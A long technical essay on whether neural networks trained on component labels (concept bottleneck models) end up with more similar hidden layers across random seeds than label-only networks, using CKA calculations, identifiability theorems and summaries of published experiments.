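Both lists average 1. Only two pairs differ from the average, by the same amount and in opposite directions, so the correlation between the lists is −1. Hermann and Lampinen say only that the correlation is negative. Its exact value depends on the distance measure, and is −0.79 if the distances are not squared. Linear CKA for the two layers is 0.2.

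Rotating each layer by 45 degrees replaces its two units with their sum and difference, up to scale, and this explains the CKA of 0.2. In network A, the difference is XOR and the sum is $a+b$, the number of conditions that hold. In network B, the sum is XOR and the difference is $a-b$, which shows which condition holds when only one does. The two layers share only the XOR direction, because $a+b$ and $a-b$ are uncorrelated when the four combinations of $a$ and $b$ are equally common. In both layers the other direction has twice the variance of the XOR direction, so the CKA is $1^2/(1^2+2^2)=0.2$.

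Neither layer keeps enough information to recover the components. Network A gives red-only and round-only shapes the same activations, so no probe could distinguish them. Network B does the same with the first and last rows of the table. If two seeds of a label-only network learned these two solutions, both would be perfectly accurate, but their similarity would be near the bottom of the scale.

Real networks trained on XOR do show positive similarity. Hermann and Lampinen think this is probably because a very wide hidden layer is likely to contain some units of both kinds. If three-quarters of the units in one layer are of network A's kind and the rest are of network B's kind, and a second layer has the opposite mix, their CKA is 0.71. A mixed layer also holds both components, because $a+b$ and $a-b$ together determine $a$ and $b$. A wide label-only network could therefore end up with readable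 components, even though predicting the label doesn't require them to be readable.

### Requiring both components to be readable

Now suppose training forces the two hidden units to make both components readable. For every picture, one weighted sum of the units plus a constant has to equal $a$, and another has to equal $b$. If $h(x)$ is the column of two activations for picture $x$, $R$ is the $2\times2$ matrix of weights and $r$ holds the two constants, this means

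$$R\,h(x)+r=\begin{pmatrix}a\\ b\end{pmatrix}.$$

The right-hand side takes four values that don't lie on a single line. If $R$ had no inverse, the left-hand side could only produce points on a line, so $R$ must have an inverse, and

$$h(x)=R^{-1}\left(\begin{pmatrix}a\\ b\end{pmatrix}-r\right).$$

A second network that meets the same requirement has its own $R$ and $r$, but its layer is also a linear mixture of $a$ and $b$ plus a shift, so each layer is an invertible affine map (a linear map followed by a shift) of the other. The same argument works for $k$ components and $k$ units, as long as the components don't all lie on one line or plane. Networks A and B no longer qualify, because each merges pictures with different components.

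This is a real constraint, but it leaves room for low scores, because CKA is sensitive to stretching. If one network spreads its activations $s$ times as far along $a$ as along $b$, and the other does the reverse, the CKA between them is

$$\frac{2s^2}{1+s^4},$$

which is 0.47 at $s=2$ and 0.22 at $s=3$. So a CKA of about 0.2 can come from two layers that lack both components, or from two layers that hold both and nothing else. Plain CCA, which ignores every invertible linear map, would give the second pair a perfect score.

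### Why wide layers stay free

Most hidden layers have far more units than there are components. The argument above then fails, because $R$ has more columns than rows and many different layers satisfy the equation.

Take two component-trained networks with ten hidden units each. Two directions in each layer hold the components, uncorrelated and with variance 1. The other eight directions each have variance 0.5 and are unrelated to each other, to the components and to anything in the other network. Since CKA ignores rotation, we can treat each of these directions as a unit. Only the two shared directions covary across the networks, so the numerator of CKA is $1^2+1^2=2$. In the denominator, each layer contributes the square root of the sum of its own squared variances:

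$$\sqrt{2\cdot 1^2+8\cdot 0.5^2}=\sqrt4=2.$$

The CKA is therefore $2/(2\cdot2)=0.5$, although a linear probe would recover both components perfectly from either network. The ten correlations found by plain CCA average only 0.2, because eight of the ten directions have no counterpart.

In general, with $k$ shared directions of variance $v$ and $m$ unrelated ones of variance $w$ in each network,

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{k\,v^2}{k\,v^2+m\,w^2}.$$

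With 50 free directions instead of eight, the score falls to 0.14. With eight free directions of half the variance, it rises to 0.8. Two research groups could train equally good component-trained networks and report very different same-recipe similarities simply because their layers differ in width. (A researcher who can estimate the variance in the free directions can correct a score for them.)

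The component loss leaves these directions free because it depends on the layer's activations only through two weighted sums. Moving the activations along a direction that changes neither sum leaves every prediction the same, so the loss neither rewards nor penalizes variation along it. The variation that remains after training depends on the starting weights, the earlier layers and any penalty on large weights.

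Free directions can still agree between seeds. Kapoor and colleagues attributed most of the agreement between networks to their shared images and architecture, and these influence the free directions too. The example assumes the free directions don't agree at all, so 0.5 is the lowest score its variances allow.

### What a network's behaviour can reveal about its layers

Sevetlidis (2026), in *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning*, generalises examples like these. A network can be split into a representation $h$, which maps the input to the activations of some layer, and a head $t$, which maps those activations to the output. Together they compute the predictor, the function $t(h(x))$. Many pairs $(h,t)$ give the same predictor, as networks A and B do. Sevetlidis calls the set of all such pairs a fibre, and proves that the predictor determines a property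 of the representation exactly when that property is the same for every pair in the fibre.

We prove this by comparing pairs with the same predictor. If two of them differ in the property, we can't tell from the predictor which one we have. If they all agree, the predictor determines the property.

Sevetlidis also gives a recipe for building pairs that disagree. Take any representation $h$ and any further fact $q(x)$ about the input, and define

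$$h^q(x)=\big(h(x),\,q(x)\big),\qquad t^q(u,v)=t(u).$$

The new representation has $q$ attached, and the new head ignores it, so the output is the same for every input, and so is the loss. In the running example, we could add a unit for redness to network A and give it an outgoing weight of zero. The network would still compute XOR, and a probe could now read redness from it perfectly. So we can't tell whether a network's hidden layer represents redness just from knowing that the network computes XOR.

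Sevetlidis added a label for each picture's style (such as photograph or sketch) to the representations of image classifiers. On the OfficeHome dataset, this raised a probe's accuracy at reading the style from 66.7% to 100% without changing any of the classifiers' predictions. Both results were guaranteed, because the label was added by hand and the head didn't use it. The demonstration illustrates the theorem but doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such extra information.

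A second experiment is more informative about seeds. Sevetlidis trained classifiers to tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs where the background, water or land, can serve as a shortcut. Each method was run with ten seeds, and every network started from the same pretrained image model. With label-only training, the accuracy of a probe for the background barely varied across seeds (mean 88.7%, standard deviation 0.5 points), but the layer's effective rank, roughly the number of directions over which its activations spread, varied widely (mean 35.7, standard deviation 18.9). Training with a deterministic bottleneck reduced the mean effective rank to 1.9, with a standard deviation of 0.4, at similar accuracy.

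The theorem depends on which pairs we admit. A layer with exactly two units, for example, may have no room for anything extra. Sevetlidis lists three ways to still establish a property: restrict the architecture or the training to exclude the disagreeing pairs, rely on a rule that selects one pair for each predictor, or measure the representation directly. An optimiser with a fixed seed is one such selection rule, which is why a single trained network has definite properties that its training recipe doesn't guarantee.

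Component training changes the predictor so that its outputs include $a$ and $b$. Every pair of representation and head that gives those outputs must therefore have a representation from which the head can compute $a$ and $b$. If the head is linear, both components must be linearly readable from the representation, so this property follows from the network's behaviour. The variances, the relative stretching of the components and everything the head doesn't use still vary among pairs with the same outputs.

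### When theory promises agreement

Several theorems seem to contradict this. They prove that networks trained on the same task end up with the same representation, but under assumptions that explain the difference.

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, study the last hidden layer of a classifier. The network gives each class $y$ a vector of weights $w_y$ and computes the class probabilities from the products $w_y^{\mathsf T}h(x)$ using softmax, a function that exponentiates these numbers and scales the results so that they sum to 1. Suppose a second network, with layer $h'$ and weights $w'_y$, gives exactly the same probabilities for every input. Taking the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of class $y$ and class 0 cancels the scaling and leaves

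$$(w_y-w_0)^{\mathsf T}h(x)=(w'_y-w'_0)^{\mathsf T}h'(x).$$

Each further class gives one more equation of this kind. If the layer has $M$ units and there are at least $M+1$ classes, we can solve $M of these equations for $h'(x)$, as long as the weight differences are linearly independent. The solution is an invertible linear map of $h(x)$, so the two layers agree up to that map.

The theorem's usefulness depends on the number of classes. A yes-or-no label has two classes and gives one equation, so the theorem covers only a layer with a single unit. It can't be extended to two units with two classes, because networks A and B have that setup and identical outputs, yet no linear map turns one layer into the other.

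By the same reasoning, each yes-or-no component is a two-class problem and fixes one weighted sum of the last layer's units, so $k$ components fix at most $k$ directions. In a last layer of 512 units, the 112 bird attributes used by Koh and colleagues would leave at least 400 directions free. A label with 200 species could fix up to 199. A label with many classes can therefore constrain a layer more than a list of components does, although the directions it fixes may not be the ones needed to find those components.

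Even the fixed directions are the same across seeds only if the networks' probabilities are exactly equal. Trained networks only come close to this, and small differences in probability can come with large differences in activation. If one network's score for "red" is 8 and another's is 12, their probabilities are 0.9997 and 0.999994. The loss is almost the same for both, but the second score is 50% larger. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, cite a 2025 proof that language models' next-word probabilities can be close by a standard measure while their last hidden layers differ.

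Roeder and colleagues also tested how well the theorem holds with finite data. In a simulation with 18 classes and a two-unit layer, which satisfies every assumption, two networks with different starting weights agreed almost perfectly after a linear map. On a self-supervised image task, where training wasn't guaranteed to find the optimum, agreement grew with the amount of data and the width of the networks. Across four sizes of the language model GPT-2, the last layers were much more alike than the earlier ones, to which the theorem doesn't apply. The researchers measured agreement in all three tests with forms of canonical correlation, so CKA could be much lower for the same networks.

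Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, deal with layers that have more units than they need. They assume that hidden variables $z$ generate the input, and that the log-odds between any two classes are a weighted sum of those variables. The effective dimension $n'$ is the number of independent weighted sums of $z$ that the class probabilities depend on. If the layer has at least $n'$ units, every network with the lowest possible loss has the form

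$$h=Az+\nu(z),$$

where $A$ is a matrix and the head ignores $\nu(z)$ completely. The part that the head uses is linear in the hidden variables, and the rest can be any function at all. This is the ten-unit example again: $Az$ is the pair of shared directions, and $\nu(z)$ covers the eight free ones. If the layer has fewer than $n'$ units, the best solution is generally nonlinear and the guarantee disappears.

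For a yes-or-no label, $n'$ is at most 1, so the theorem fixes a single direction. Under XOR, this direction can't be a mixture of $a$ and $b$, because the log-odds of XOR aren't a weighted sum of the two. If the network instead predicts which of the four combinations a picture shows, and graded amounts of redness and roundness each shift the odds independently, then $n'$ is 2 and the theorem recovers the plane containing $a$ and $b$.

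Zhou and Klindt also prove stronger results, under more assumptions, in which each variable can be recovered separately. In one, every unit matches one hidden variable, up to order and scale. This requires exactly as many units as variables, activations that are never negative, a particular distribution for the variables, a fixed amount of variation within each class, and a preference for small activations. In their simulations, networks trained from ten seeds per configuration all recovered the variables almost perfectly up to a linear map, but single units matched single variables only with both the required distribution and non-negative activations. Another result covers sparse variables, most of which are zero for any given input, and recovers them by processing the activations after training. A wide layer in an ordinary component-trained network doesn't meet the first set of conditions,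 so its units aren't guaranteed to match the components or to be the same from seed to seed.

Nelson and colleagues give the most general positive result, which covers layers at any depth. They separate two meanings of "identifiable" that are often confused. Statistical identifiability means that retraining the same model gives the same representation, up to some simple map and an error $\epsilon$. Structural identifiability means that the representation matches the true factors behind the data. Neither implies the other in the examples above. If every seed of a label-only network found network A's solution, the networks would agree perfectly, but none would hold the components. The ten-unit networks hold the components but agree only halfway.

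Their theorem on agreement assumes that training fixes the network's outputs. A hidden layer is then the same across retrainings, up to rotation, reflection and shift, with an error of

$$\epsilon=c\,\Delta\sqrt{2L+L^2},$$

where $c$ and $\Delta$ do not depend on the model and $L$ measures how much the head distorts distances. If nearby activations are always exactly as far apart as the outputs they lead to, $L$ is 0 and so is the error. If the head can stretch or shrink distances by up to 10%, the error is 0.46 times $c\,\Delta$, and if it can double or halve them, 1.73 times.

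This assumption rules out the ten-unit example, because a head that ignores eight of ten directions shrinks distances along them to zero, which no finite $L$ allows. The theorem applies best to models such as autoencoders, which have to reconstruct their input and so can't discard much of it. Nelson and colleagues argue that many common regularisation methods push networks towards preserving distances, but they acknowledge that the condition is hard to test. The condition seems unlikely to hold for a network that reduces a photograph to two yes-or-no answers, unless the hidden layer has already discarded everything else.

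The theorems agree with the examples. Training determines what the outputs use, up to a map that depends on the setting. Networks trained from different seeds agree beyond that only if the layer has little or no spare capacity.

### The outputs of a concept bottleneck network

Two concept bottleneck networks trained from different seeds can be compared in three places: the yes-or-no component predictions, the scores behind those predictions, and the layers below. Training constrains the predictions most tightly because it pushes every network towards the same correct answers, so two networks disagree on a prediction only when one of them is wrong.

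*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) reports that the accuracy of these predictions, averaged over components, was 84.8% on CIFAR-10, 96.3% on the bird photographs and 98.1% on AwA2, a set of animal photographs. Each figure had a spread of 0.1 or 0.2 points, presumably over repeated training runs.

Networks trained from different seeds can have the same accuracy but make different mistakes. If two networks each predict a component correctly on 84.8% of images, they could disagree on anywhere from 0% to 30.4% of the images. At 96.3% accuracy, they could disagree on at most 7.4%. Where errors are this rare, the component predictions will be nearly the same in every seed. On CIFAR-10 they might not be, and Almudévar and colleagues don't report how often two networks' predictions agree.

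### Soft scores and leakage

The network usually computes a soft score from its lower layers, then turns that score into a probability that the component is present. The component loss pushes the score well above zero when the component is present and well below zero when it is absent. Beyond that, it hardly constrains the score's exact size, and the size can carry other information.

In the running example, this can get around the bottleneck even if the final layer is linear and so can't compute XOR from clean components. Suppose the network produces these scores:

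| Shape | Score for red | Score for round | Round minus red |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| red and round | 3 | 12 | 9 |
| neither | −12 | −3 | 9 |
| red only | 3 | −3 | −6 |
| round only | −3 | 3 | 6 |

Every sign is correct, and every component prediction has at least 95% confidence. But the sizes of the scores also encode the label, because the difference between the two scores is above 7.5 exactly when XOR is 0. A single linear layer can now compute the label from the scores.

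The CKA between these scores and clean scores, which have the same size for every picture, is 0.78. Two seeds could therefore predict every component correctly and still have a similarity well below 1, even at the bottleneck. The affine result for two-unit layers doesn't rule this out, because it assumed that weighted sums of the units equal the components exactly, while here the scores only need the correct sign.

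Almudévar and colleagues measured how much leakage occurs in practice. They withheld some known factors from the list of components, such as the floor colour in pictures of simple three-dimensional objects. They then calculated the percentage of the uncertainty about a withheld factor that the bottleneck layer removes once the true components are known. They did this separately for factors they treated as related to the label and, on two datasets, for unrelated ones.

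| Dataset | Related factors, label-only network | Related factors, concept bottleneck | Unrelated factors, label-only network | Unrelated factors, concept bottleneck |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MPI3D | 35.0 ± 1.9 | 28.1 ± 0.5 | 11.3 ± 0.1 | 7.4 ± 1.9 |
| Shapes3D | 45.5 ± 6.4 | 18.1 ± 2.9 | 42.7 ± 9.1 | 20.6 ± 3.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 19.8 ± 0.7 | 18.5 ± 0.7 | not tested | not tested |
| Birds | 3.8 ± 1.0 | 3.8 ± 0.8 | not tested | not tested |
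| AwA2 | 1.5 ± 0.3 | 1.4 ± 0.3 | not tested | not tested |

Training on components made almost no difference to leakage on the three photograph datasets, and reduced it without eliminating it on the other two. The unrelated factors are the clearest example of something training did not constrain. In Shapes3D, scene orientation had no bearing on the label, so neither loss rewarded the network for keeping information about it, but the scores still removed a fifth of the uncertainty about it.

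A network can also rely on leakage for the whole task. On Shapes3D, the named components are weak predictors of the label, and two variants of the concept bottleneck network that predict the label from yes-or-no component decisions were right only 29.7% of the time. The ordinary version was right 100% of the time. On some datasets, the ordinary version's errors increased when researchers corrected many of its component scores by hand, which Almudévar and colleagues attribute to the leaked information.

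If the ± figures show the spread over training runs, they are the nearest published evidence on how much the seed changes a concept bottleneck. On Shapes3D, component accuracy was 100% for every type of network, while leakage averaged 18.1 with a spread of 2.9 points, about 16% of the average. For the unrelated factors on MPI3D, the spread was about a quarter of the average. So the amount of leaked information appears to vary between runs even when component accuracy doesn't. We can't tell from these figures whether the leaked information takes the same form each time, which matters more for a similarity score.

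High accuracy on the label does not rule out leakage. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) studies bottlenecks that researchers add to an already trained network by learning a map from its activations to component scores. It found that random maps, whose scores mean nothing, can still give competitive accuracy on the label.

In their explanation of the simplest case, the activations occupy only $m$ directions of the layer. A random map turns them into $K$ weighted sums, with $K$ at least $m$, and passes each sum through an invertible squashing function. The final classifier can then undo the squashing, solve the linear equations to recover the original activations, and apply the original network's last layer to them. The classifier has to be flexible enough to learn this, but nothing in the training prevents it. So when a trained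 bottleneck has many soft scores, good label prediction is weak evidence that the network reaches the label through the components.

One remedy is to give each score a fixed target. Almudévar and colleagues add a penalty that pulls the score towards 3 when a yes-or-no component is present and towards −3 when it is absent. With a strong penalty, measured leakage fell to zero on MPI3D and Shapes3D, but label accuracy fell to 24.9% and 30.1% respectively, about the same as the yes-or-no variants. The penalty should also make the scores more alike across seeds, since two networks that reach the targets have the same scores, though Almudévar and colleagues don't test this. On CIFAR-10, leakage fell only from 18.5% to 17.6%, so the remedy may not work as well on real photographs.

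### The layers below the bottleneck

Researchers usually want to compare hidden layers, because a label-only network has no component scores, but component training guarantees the least about these layers. Every layer up to the bottleneck must keep enough information for later layers to compute $a$ and $b$, which rules out layers like those of networks A and B that merge pictures with different components. But component training doesn't require the components to be linearly readable until the layer just before the scores. In earlier layers, two networks could hold the same components in forms that no linear map would convert into each other.

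Free directions are probably common in these layers too. The leakage figures show that irrelevant information reaches the scores, which it can only do by passing through the layers below. Hermann and Lampinen likewise found that networks trained to recognise one feature of a picture kept partial information about the others. We would need to measure how much of this is the same from seed to seed.

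A brief search found no study that compares the hidden layers of component-trained networks across seeds. The published work on concept bottleneck networks covers accuracy, leakage and the effect of correcting components. The nearest figures come from label-only networks, such as the 44% to 84% of shared variance that Mehrer and colleagues found in the later layers of image classifiers. Component training could raise these values by giving the networks more directions in common, or it could leave them much the same if most of the variance lies in directions that the components don't fix.

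## Does supervising more quantities make networks from different seeds more alike?

One reason to expect component training to make same-recipe networks more similar is that networks that learn more tasks have fewer possible solutions. A representation that serves two tasks also serves each of them alone, but many representations that serve one task fail at the other. Huh and colleagues call this the multitask scaling hypothesis. They link it to the contravariance principle of Cao and Yamins, according to which harder goals have smaller sets of solutions.

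A label-only network is trained on one output, while a multitask network for $a$, $b$ and their XOR is trained on three. The ten-unit layers from the previous section, in which a fixed direction has twice the variance of a free one, give an idea of how much the extra outputs could increase similarity between seeds. The CKA between two seeds is 0.31 if the label fixes one direction, 0.50 if two components fix two, and 0.63 if two components and their XOR fix three.

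The counting argument strictly applies only when the longer list of tasks includes the shorter one. A network trained on $a$ and $b$ alone may not meet this condition, because a linear output can't compute XOR from two clean components. In a concept bottleneck network with a flexible enough final part, the condition holds, because any lower layer that works for the components also works for the label.

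Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that solved more of a benchmark's tasks had more similar representations. The models also differed in architecture, data and training objective, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the number of tasks.

### Fewer solutions can still be far apart

A task with only two solutions can produce less similar networks than a task with a thousand, if the thousand are nearly identical. Suppose training reduces the last hidden layer of a label-only network to the label alone. Every seed then gives the same layer up to scale, so the CKA between seeds is 1. Component-trained networks have to keep two directions, and their CKA falls below 1 if the relative scale of those directions varies between seeds. Supervising more quantities would then make the networks less alike.

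The hypothesis is about how many solutions exist, but the similarity between seeds depends on which ones training finds. Huh and colleagues also propose that networks are biased towards simple solutions, which could make label-only networks agree with each other too. That bias isn't always strong enough to make networks agree. Huang, Singh and colleagues studied 3,400 recurrent networks (networks that process a sequence step by step) on four tasks from neuroscience in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024). They describe how networks that perform similarly on the same task can have very different internal solutions.

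### Seven questions about one map

Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, tested the hypothesis on small Transformers that answer questions about 5,075 real cities. There are seven tasks:

- the distance between two cities
- the compass direction from one city to another
- the angle that three cities form
- the area of the triangle between three cities
- the perimeter of a polygon with cities at its corners
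- whether a city lies inside the region that other cities enclose
- whether two line segments between cities cross

A typical training example is the string `dist(c_0865,c_4879)=769`. The city numbers are random, so they give no clue to location, and the networks never receive coordinates.

Park trained networks with three seeds on each task alone and on selected pairs of tasks. To compare two networks, he fed both the same city numbers and recorded the activations of layer 5 of 6 at the last digit of each number and at the character after it. This gave a table for each network with one row of 256 numbers per city, and he compared the two tables using linear CKA.

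| Networks compared | CKA at layer 5 |
| --- | --- |
| One task each, different tasks | as low as 0.48 |
| Two tasks each, different pairs | above 0.84 |
| Two tasks each, same pair, different seeds | 0.89 or higher |

The figures exclude networks trained only on the crossing task, for reasons explained below. Some pairs in the second row share a task, which could raise their scores, so Park also averaged over networks with no task in common. In layers 4 to 6, this average rose from one task to two, then stayed at about 0.85 with three. In layer 3, it was still rising at three tasks.

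The comparison between seeds is the closest to same-recipe similarity. Park reports that networks trained on a single task varied substantially between seeds. The CKA between networks trained on the same tasks from different seeds rose with the number of tasks, as the hypothesis predicts. But there were only three seeds per combination, so one unusual run can change an average substantially.

Linear probes could recover the coordinates almost perfectly from every single-task network except the one trained on crossing. Since these networks already had information about location, the extra tasks mainly made the layers arrange that information, and whatever else they held, in more similar ways. A CKA of around 0.5 between two of these networks would be weak evidence that one of them lacked the coordinates.

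Park argues that the variety of tasks, and not just the quantity of data, produces the agreement, but his design doesn't fully separate the two. Every run processed 42 million examples, and each task had its own million distinct ones. A single-task network therefore saw one million distinct examples 42 times each, while a two-task network saw two million 21 times each. Roeder and colleagues had found that networks trained on an image task agreed more when they had more data, so the additional distinct examples could explain some of Park's effect. Training single-task networks on two million distinct examples would test this.

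Training on the crossing task alone failed. Accuracy stayed near chance, and CKA with the other networks was close to zero. The task trained successfully when paired with any other. Park left the single-task version out of his averages, which seems right because the hypothesis is about networks that can do their tasks. But crossing is also the kind of label this comparison is about, a yes-or-no answer that depends on underlying quantities, here the coordinates of four cities. A label-only group may likewise contain runs that never learned the label, which would make the group look more varied than its successful runs are.

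### One more output can settle the function

Nakhleh, Shenouda and Nowak (2024), in *The Effects of Multi-Task Learning on ReLU Neural Network Functions*, prove a result of this kind for very simple networks. The input is a single number $x$. One hidden layer of ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, feeds $T$ outputs:

$$f(x)=\sum_k v_k\,(w_kx+b_k)_+ + Ax+c.$$

Here $(\cdot)_+$ is the ReLU, and $v_k$ contains the weights from unit $k$ to the $T$ outputs. Nakhleh and colleagues look for the networks of this form that fit the training points exactly with the smallest sum of squared weights, counting only the $w_k$ and $v_k$. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, favours such networks.

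Every output is a line with bends, and each hidden unit produces one bend. If we scale the units so that $w_k$ is 1 or −1, the vector $v_k$ gives the change in each output's slope at unit $k$'s bend. Minimising the sum of the squared weights is equivalent to minimising the sum of the Euclidean norms of these vectors, $\sum_k\lVert v_k\rVert_2$.

For example, take four points at $x=0,1,2,3$ with heights 0, 0, 1 and 4. Joining them with straight lines gives slopes of 0, 1 and 3, so the slope changes by 1 and then by 2, for a total change of 3. Another line through the same points stays flat until $x=5/3$ and then rises with slope 3. It bends only once, but its total change in slope is also 3, so with one output nothing favours either line.

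Adding a second output, with heights 0, 0, −1 and −1 at the same points, breaks the tie. The second output's slope changes by −1 at $x=1$ and by 1 at $x=2$. If both outputs use straight lines between the points, they share their two bends, and the penalty is $\sqrt{1^2+1^2}+\sqrt{2^2+1^2}=3.65$. If the first output instead has a single bend at $5/3$, that bend adds 3 and the second output's two bends add 2, for a total of 5.

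Nakhleh and colleagues prove that joining the data points with straight lines is always among the solutions with the smallest weight norm. It is the only one unless, at two neighbouring points, the vectors of slope changes (one entry per output) are both nonzero and point in exactly the same direction. With one output, this happens whenever the line bends the same way twice in a row. With two or more outputs, it has probability zero if the data come from a continuous distribution. In their experiment, networks with one output learned three different functions from three random starts. When they added a second output with random labels, all three starts led to the straight-line solution.

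Component labels are usually yes-or-no, so the probability-zero result doesn't cover them. We can count how often the coincidence occurs if every label is an independent coin flip. Checking the condition for four neighbouring points gives a probability of

$$4^{-T}-8^{-T}.$$

The chance that a run of four neighbouring points leaves a choice is 1/8 with one component, 3/64 with two, and about one in a million with ten. A hundred training points contain 97 such runs, so we would expect four or five to leave a choice with two components, and almost none with ten. In this setting, a couple of yes-or-no components would reduce the choice but not eliminate it.

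The result is also about the function the network computes, and different hidden layers can produce the same function even when that function is unique. A unit that switches on above the bend and a unit that switches on below it can produce the same bend, because the unpenalised term $Ax+c$ makes up the difference. For a bend in the middle of evenly spread inputs, the CKA between these two hidden units is only 0.36.

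The proof assumes an exact fit and the smallest possible weights. Gradient descent reached such solutions in the small experiments, but whether it does in general is an open question. For inputs with several dimensions, Nakhleh and colleagues prove only an approximate result, that with many tasks, the penalty on each task's output weights behaves more like one with a single best solution. In their example with eight points in a plane, networks trained on one task learned visibly different surfaces, but adding 100 random yes-or-no tasks made the surfaces nearly identical.

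### When the hidden layers have to match

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, prove results about hidden layers, using ReLU and a smooth relative of it. They compare the values that enter the units of a layer, before the nonlinear step. Suppose that an affine map turns one network's values into the other's at two neighbouring layers. Then some units at the earlier layer must match one to one, up to scale. The matched share is at least

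$$\frac{m}{d},$$

where $d$ is the layer's width and $m$ is the smallest number of units whose nonlinearity a network needs at that layer to solve the task. Adding outputs can't lower $m$, since a network that solves all the tasks also solves each one.

This makes the contravariance principle precise, but the guarantee is weak for wide layers. If the components require 20 units in a layer of 512, the guarantee covers only about 4% of the layer's units. It also assumes that the networks already agree up to an affine map, and whether they do is a large part of what we want to find out.

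Another theorem requires this agreement only at the last layer compared. If every layer is also minimal, which roughly means it has no redundant units, then the earlier layers match too, apart from exceptional settings of the weights. Yamins and Nayebi leave to future work whether real networks meet these conditions. Ordinary image classifiers probably don't, because they have far more units than a few components require.

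Even a perfect match between units doesn't guarantee a high CKA, because one network may have more copies of some units than the other. If one layer has a unit for red and a unit for round, while another has four identical units for red and one for round, their CKA is 0.86. With nine units for red, it is 0.78. Yamins and Nayebi show that this kind of variation, which is irrelevant to the task, can dominate raw CKA and RSA scores.

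### From city questions to component labels

None of this work trains networks on component labels, and Park's result may be weaker for networks that are. All seven of his tasks depend on the same two coordinates, so a second task uses information the network already needs, whereas predicting $b$ as well as $a$ requires different information. Training on both should still give networks from two seeds more in common, though perhaps not enough to raise CKA much. If an easy component dominates a layer, the networks might also be alike mostly in how they represent that component.

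Park also never trained a network to output the coordinates themselves, though one would have been easy to add to his design. It would have been the counterpart of a component-trained network, with crossing or inside as the label.

The data also differ, because adding component labels to a set of pictures gives the network more targets but no new pictures. Component training therefore wouldn't produce any part of Park's effect that came from the extra distinct examples.

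In Nakhleh and colleagues' experiments, networks agreed more when they were also trained to predict random labels. So even if component-trained networks are very similar across seeds, that similarity won't by itself show that the components are natural or useful.

I still expect component-trained networks to vary less than label-only ones in most cases, especially with many components and layers that aren't very wide. The evidence doesn't show how much less, and the stripped-down label layer shows that component-trained networks can also vary more.

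### When one group varies more than the other

The cross-recipe similarity depends on how much the networks in each group vary, as well as on how far apart the group averages are. Suppose the two groups have the same average, but the component-trained networks are tightly clustered around it and the label-only networks are widely scattered. A typical label-only network is then further from the component-trained networks than they are from each other.

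We can calculate the size of this effect for CKA, which is the cosine between two networks' tables of dot products. We scale every table to length 1 and average the tables for each recipe. The expected same-recipe similarity is then the squared length of that recipe's average table, and the expected cross-recipe similarity is the dot product of the two averages. If the averages point in the same direction, the cross-recipe similarity is the geometric mean of the two same-recipe similarities.

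In the invented example near the start, the same-recipe similarity was 0.95 and the cross-recipe similarity was 0.70. This gap can appear even if both recipes typically arrange the inputs in the same way. If label-only networks score only 0.52 with each other, we would expect a cross-recipe similarity of $\sqrt{0.95\times0.52}=0.70$ when the average tables match in direction. The recipes would then differ in how much the arrangement varies with the seed.

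A researcher can correct for unequal spread only after training several label-only networks as well as several component-trained ones. The individual scores are also worth keeping, because two different cases can produce a wide spread and the same average. Every label-only network could differ from the reference in its own minor way, or half of them could have learned the components and half a shortcut.

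## How does the gap between differently trained networks compare with the gap between seeds?

Koh and colleagues trained both label-only and component-trained networks, but they compared their errors, not their hidden layers. Two further literature searches found no study that measures the difference between the hidden layers of the two kinds of network and compares it with the difference between seeds. Several studies come close by training networks on different facts about the same inputs, such as an object's category and its distance from the camera, and measuring how much the choice of target changes the hidden layers.

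The studies' results seem to conflict. In one study, networks trained on very different targets are often as similar as two networks trained on the same target from different seeds. In another, networks trained on very different targets resemble an untrained network more than they resemble each other.

### Different targets, same pictures

The closest study comes from neuroscience. In *Vision CNNs trained to estimate spatial latents learned similar ventral-stream-aligned representations*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) asked whether a brain pathway known for recognising objects might also be suited to judging where they are. They used a 3D graphics program to make 1.3 million images, each showing one object from one of 117 categories at a random position and angle against a random background. Because the program placed the objects, the researchers knew the true value of every feature.

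They then trained 18-layer networks (ResNet-18) to predict different properties of the object in each image. Some learned only its distance from the camera, which takes a single output. Others learned its horizontal and vertical position (translation), its rotation, or its category. One group learned all of these and the exact object at once, using 674 outputs. Each target had eight networks with different seeds. All the networks used the same images and architecture, so any difference between two networks came from the target or the seed.

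Xie and colleagues ran 2,000 new images through the networks and computed linear CKA after layers 3, 7, 11 and 15. Up to layer 11, networks trained on different targets were often as similar as networks trained on the same target from different seeds. After layer 15, networks trained on different targets were less similar than those that differed only in seed. The rotation networks differed most from the rest. Similarly, Park's distance networks had lower CKA with networks trained on other tasks.

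Differences between seeds may partly explain the rotation result. In a related experiment, the similarity between rotation networks with different seeds was unusually uneven. As the previous section showed, a group that varies more will have lower cross-recipe similarity even if its average representation is the same as the other groups'.

In this design, the networks trained on everything correspond roughly to component-trained networks, and the category networks to label-only ones. But an object's distance and position don't determine its category, whereas $a$ and $b$ determine their AND. If training on even unrelated targets leads to similar early layers, training on a label and training on its components probably will too.

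That similarity would say little about whether the label-only network has the components. Suppose every network uses ten directions of variance 1 for general properties of the pictures, such as edges and lighting, and five more for things that differ with each seed. A component-trained network has two further directions for $a$ and $b$, also of variance 1, and the label-only network has no trace of either. The same-recipe and cross-recipe similarities are then

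$$\frac{12}{17}=0.71\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{10}{\sqrt{17\cdot15}}=0.63.$$

If $a$ and $b$ have half the variance, the scores are 0.68 and 0.66. One of the networks doesn't have the components at all, but the gap is only 0.02, which would be very hard to tell from noise with a few seeds.

Xie and colleagues have some evidence that doesn't depend on CKA. They measured how well larger, 50-layer networks predict recorded activity in four visual areas of the primate brain. The average score was 0.399 for distance networks, 0.405 for translation networks and 0.407 for networks trained on both, compared with 0.238 for untrained ones. If distance and translation networks had learned different things that each explained part of the brain activity, the networks trained on both should have scored noticeably higher. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that these scores may miss subtle differences between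 networks.

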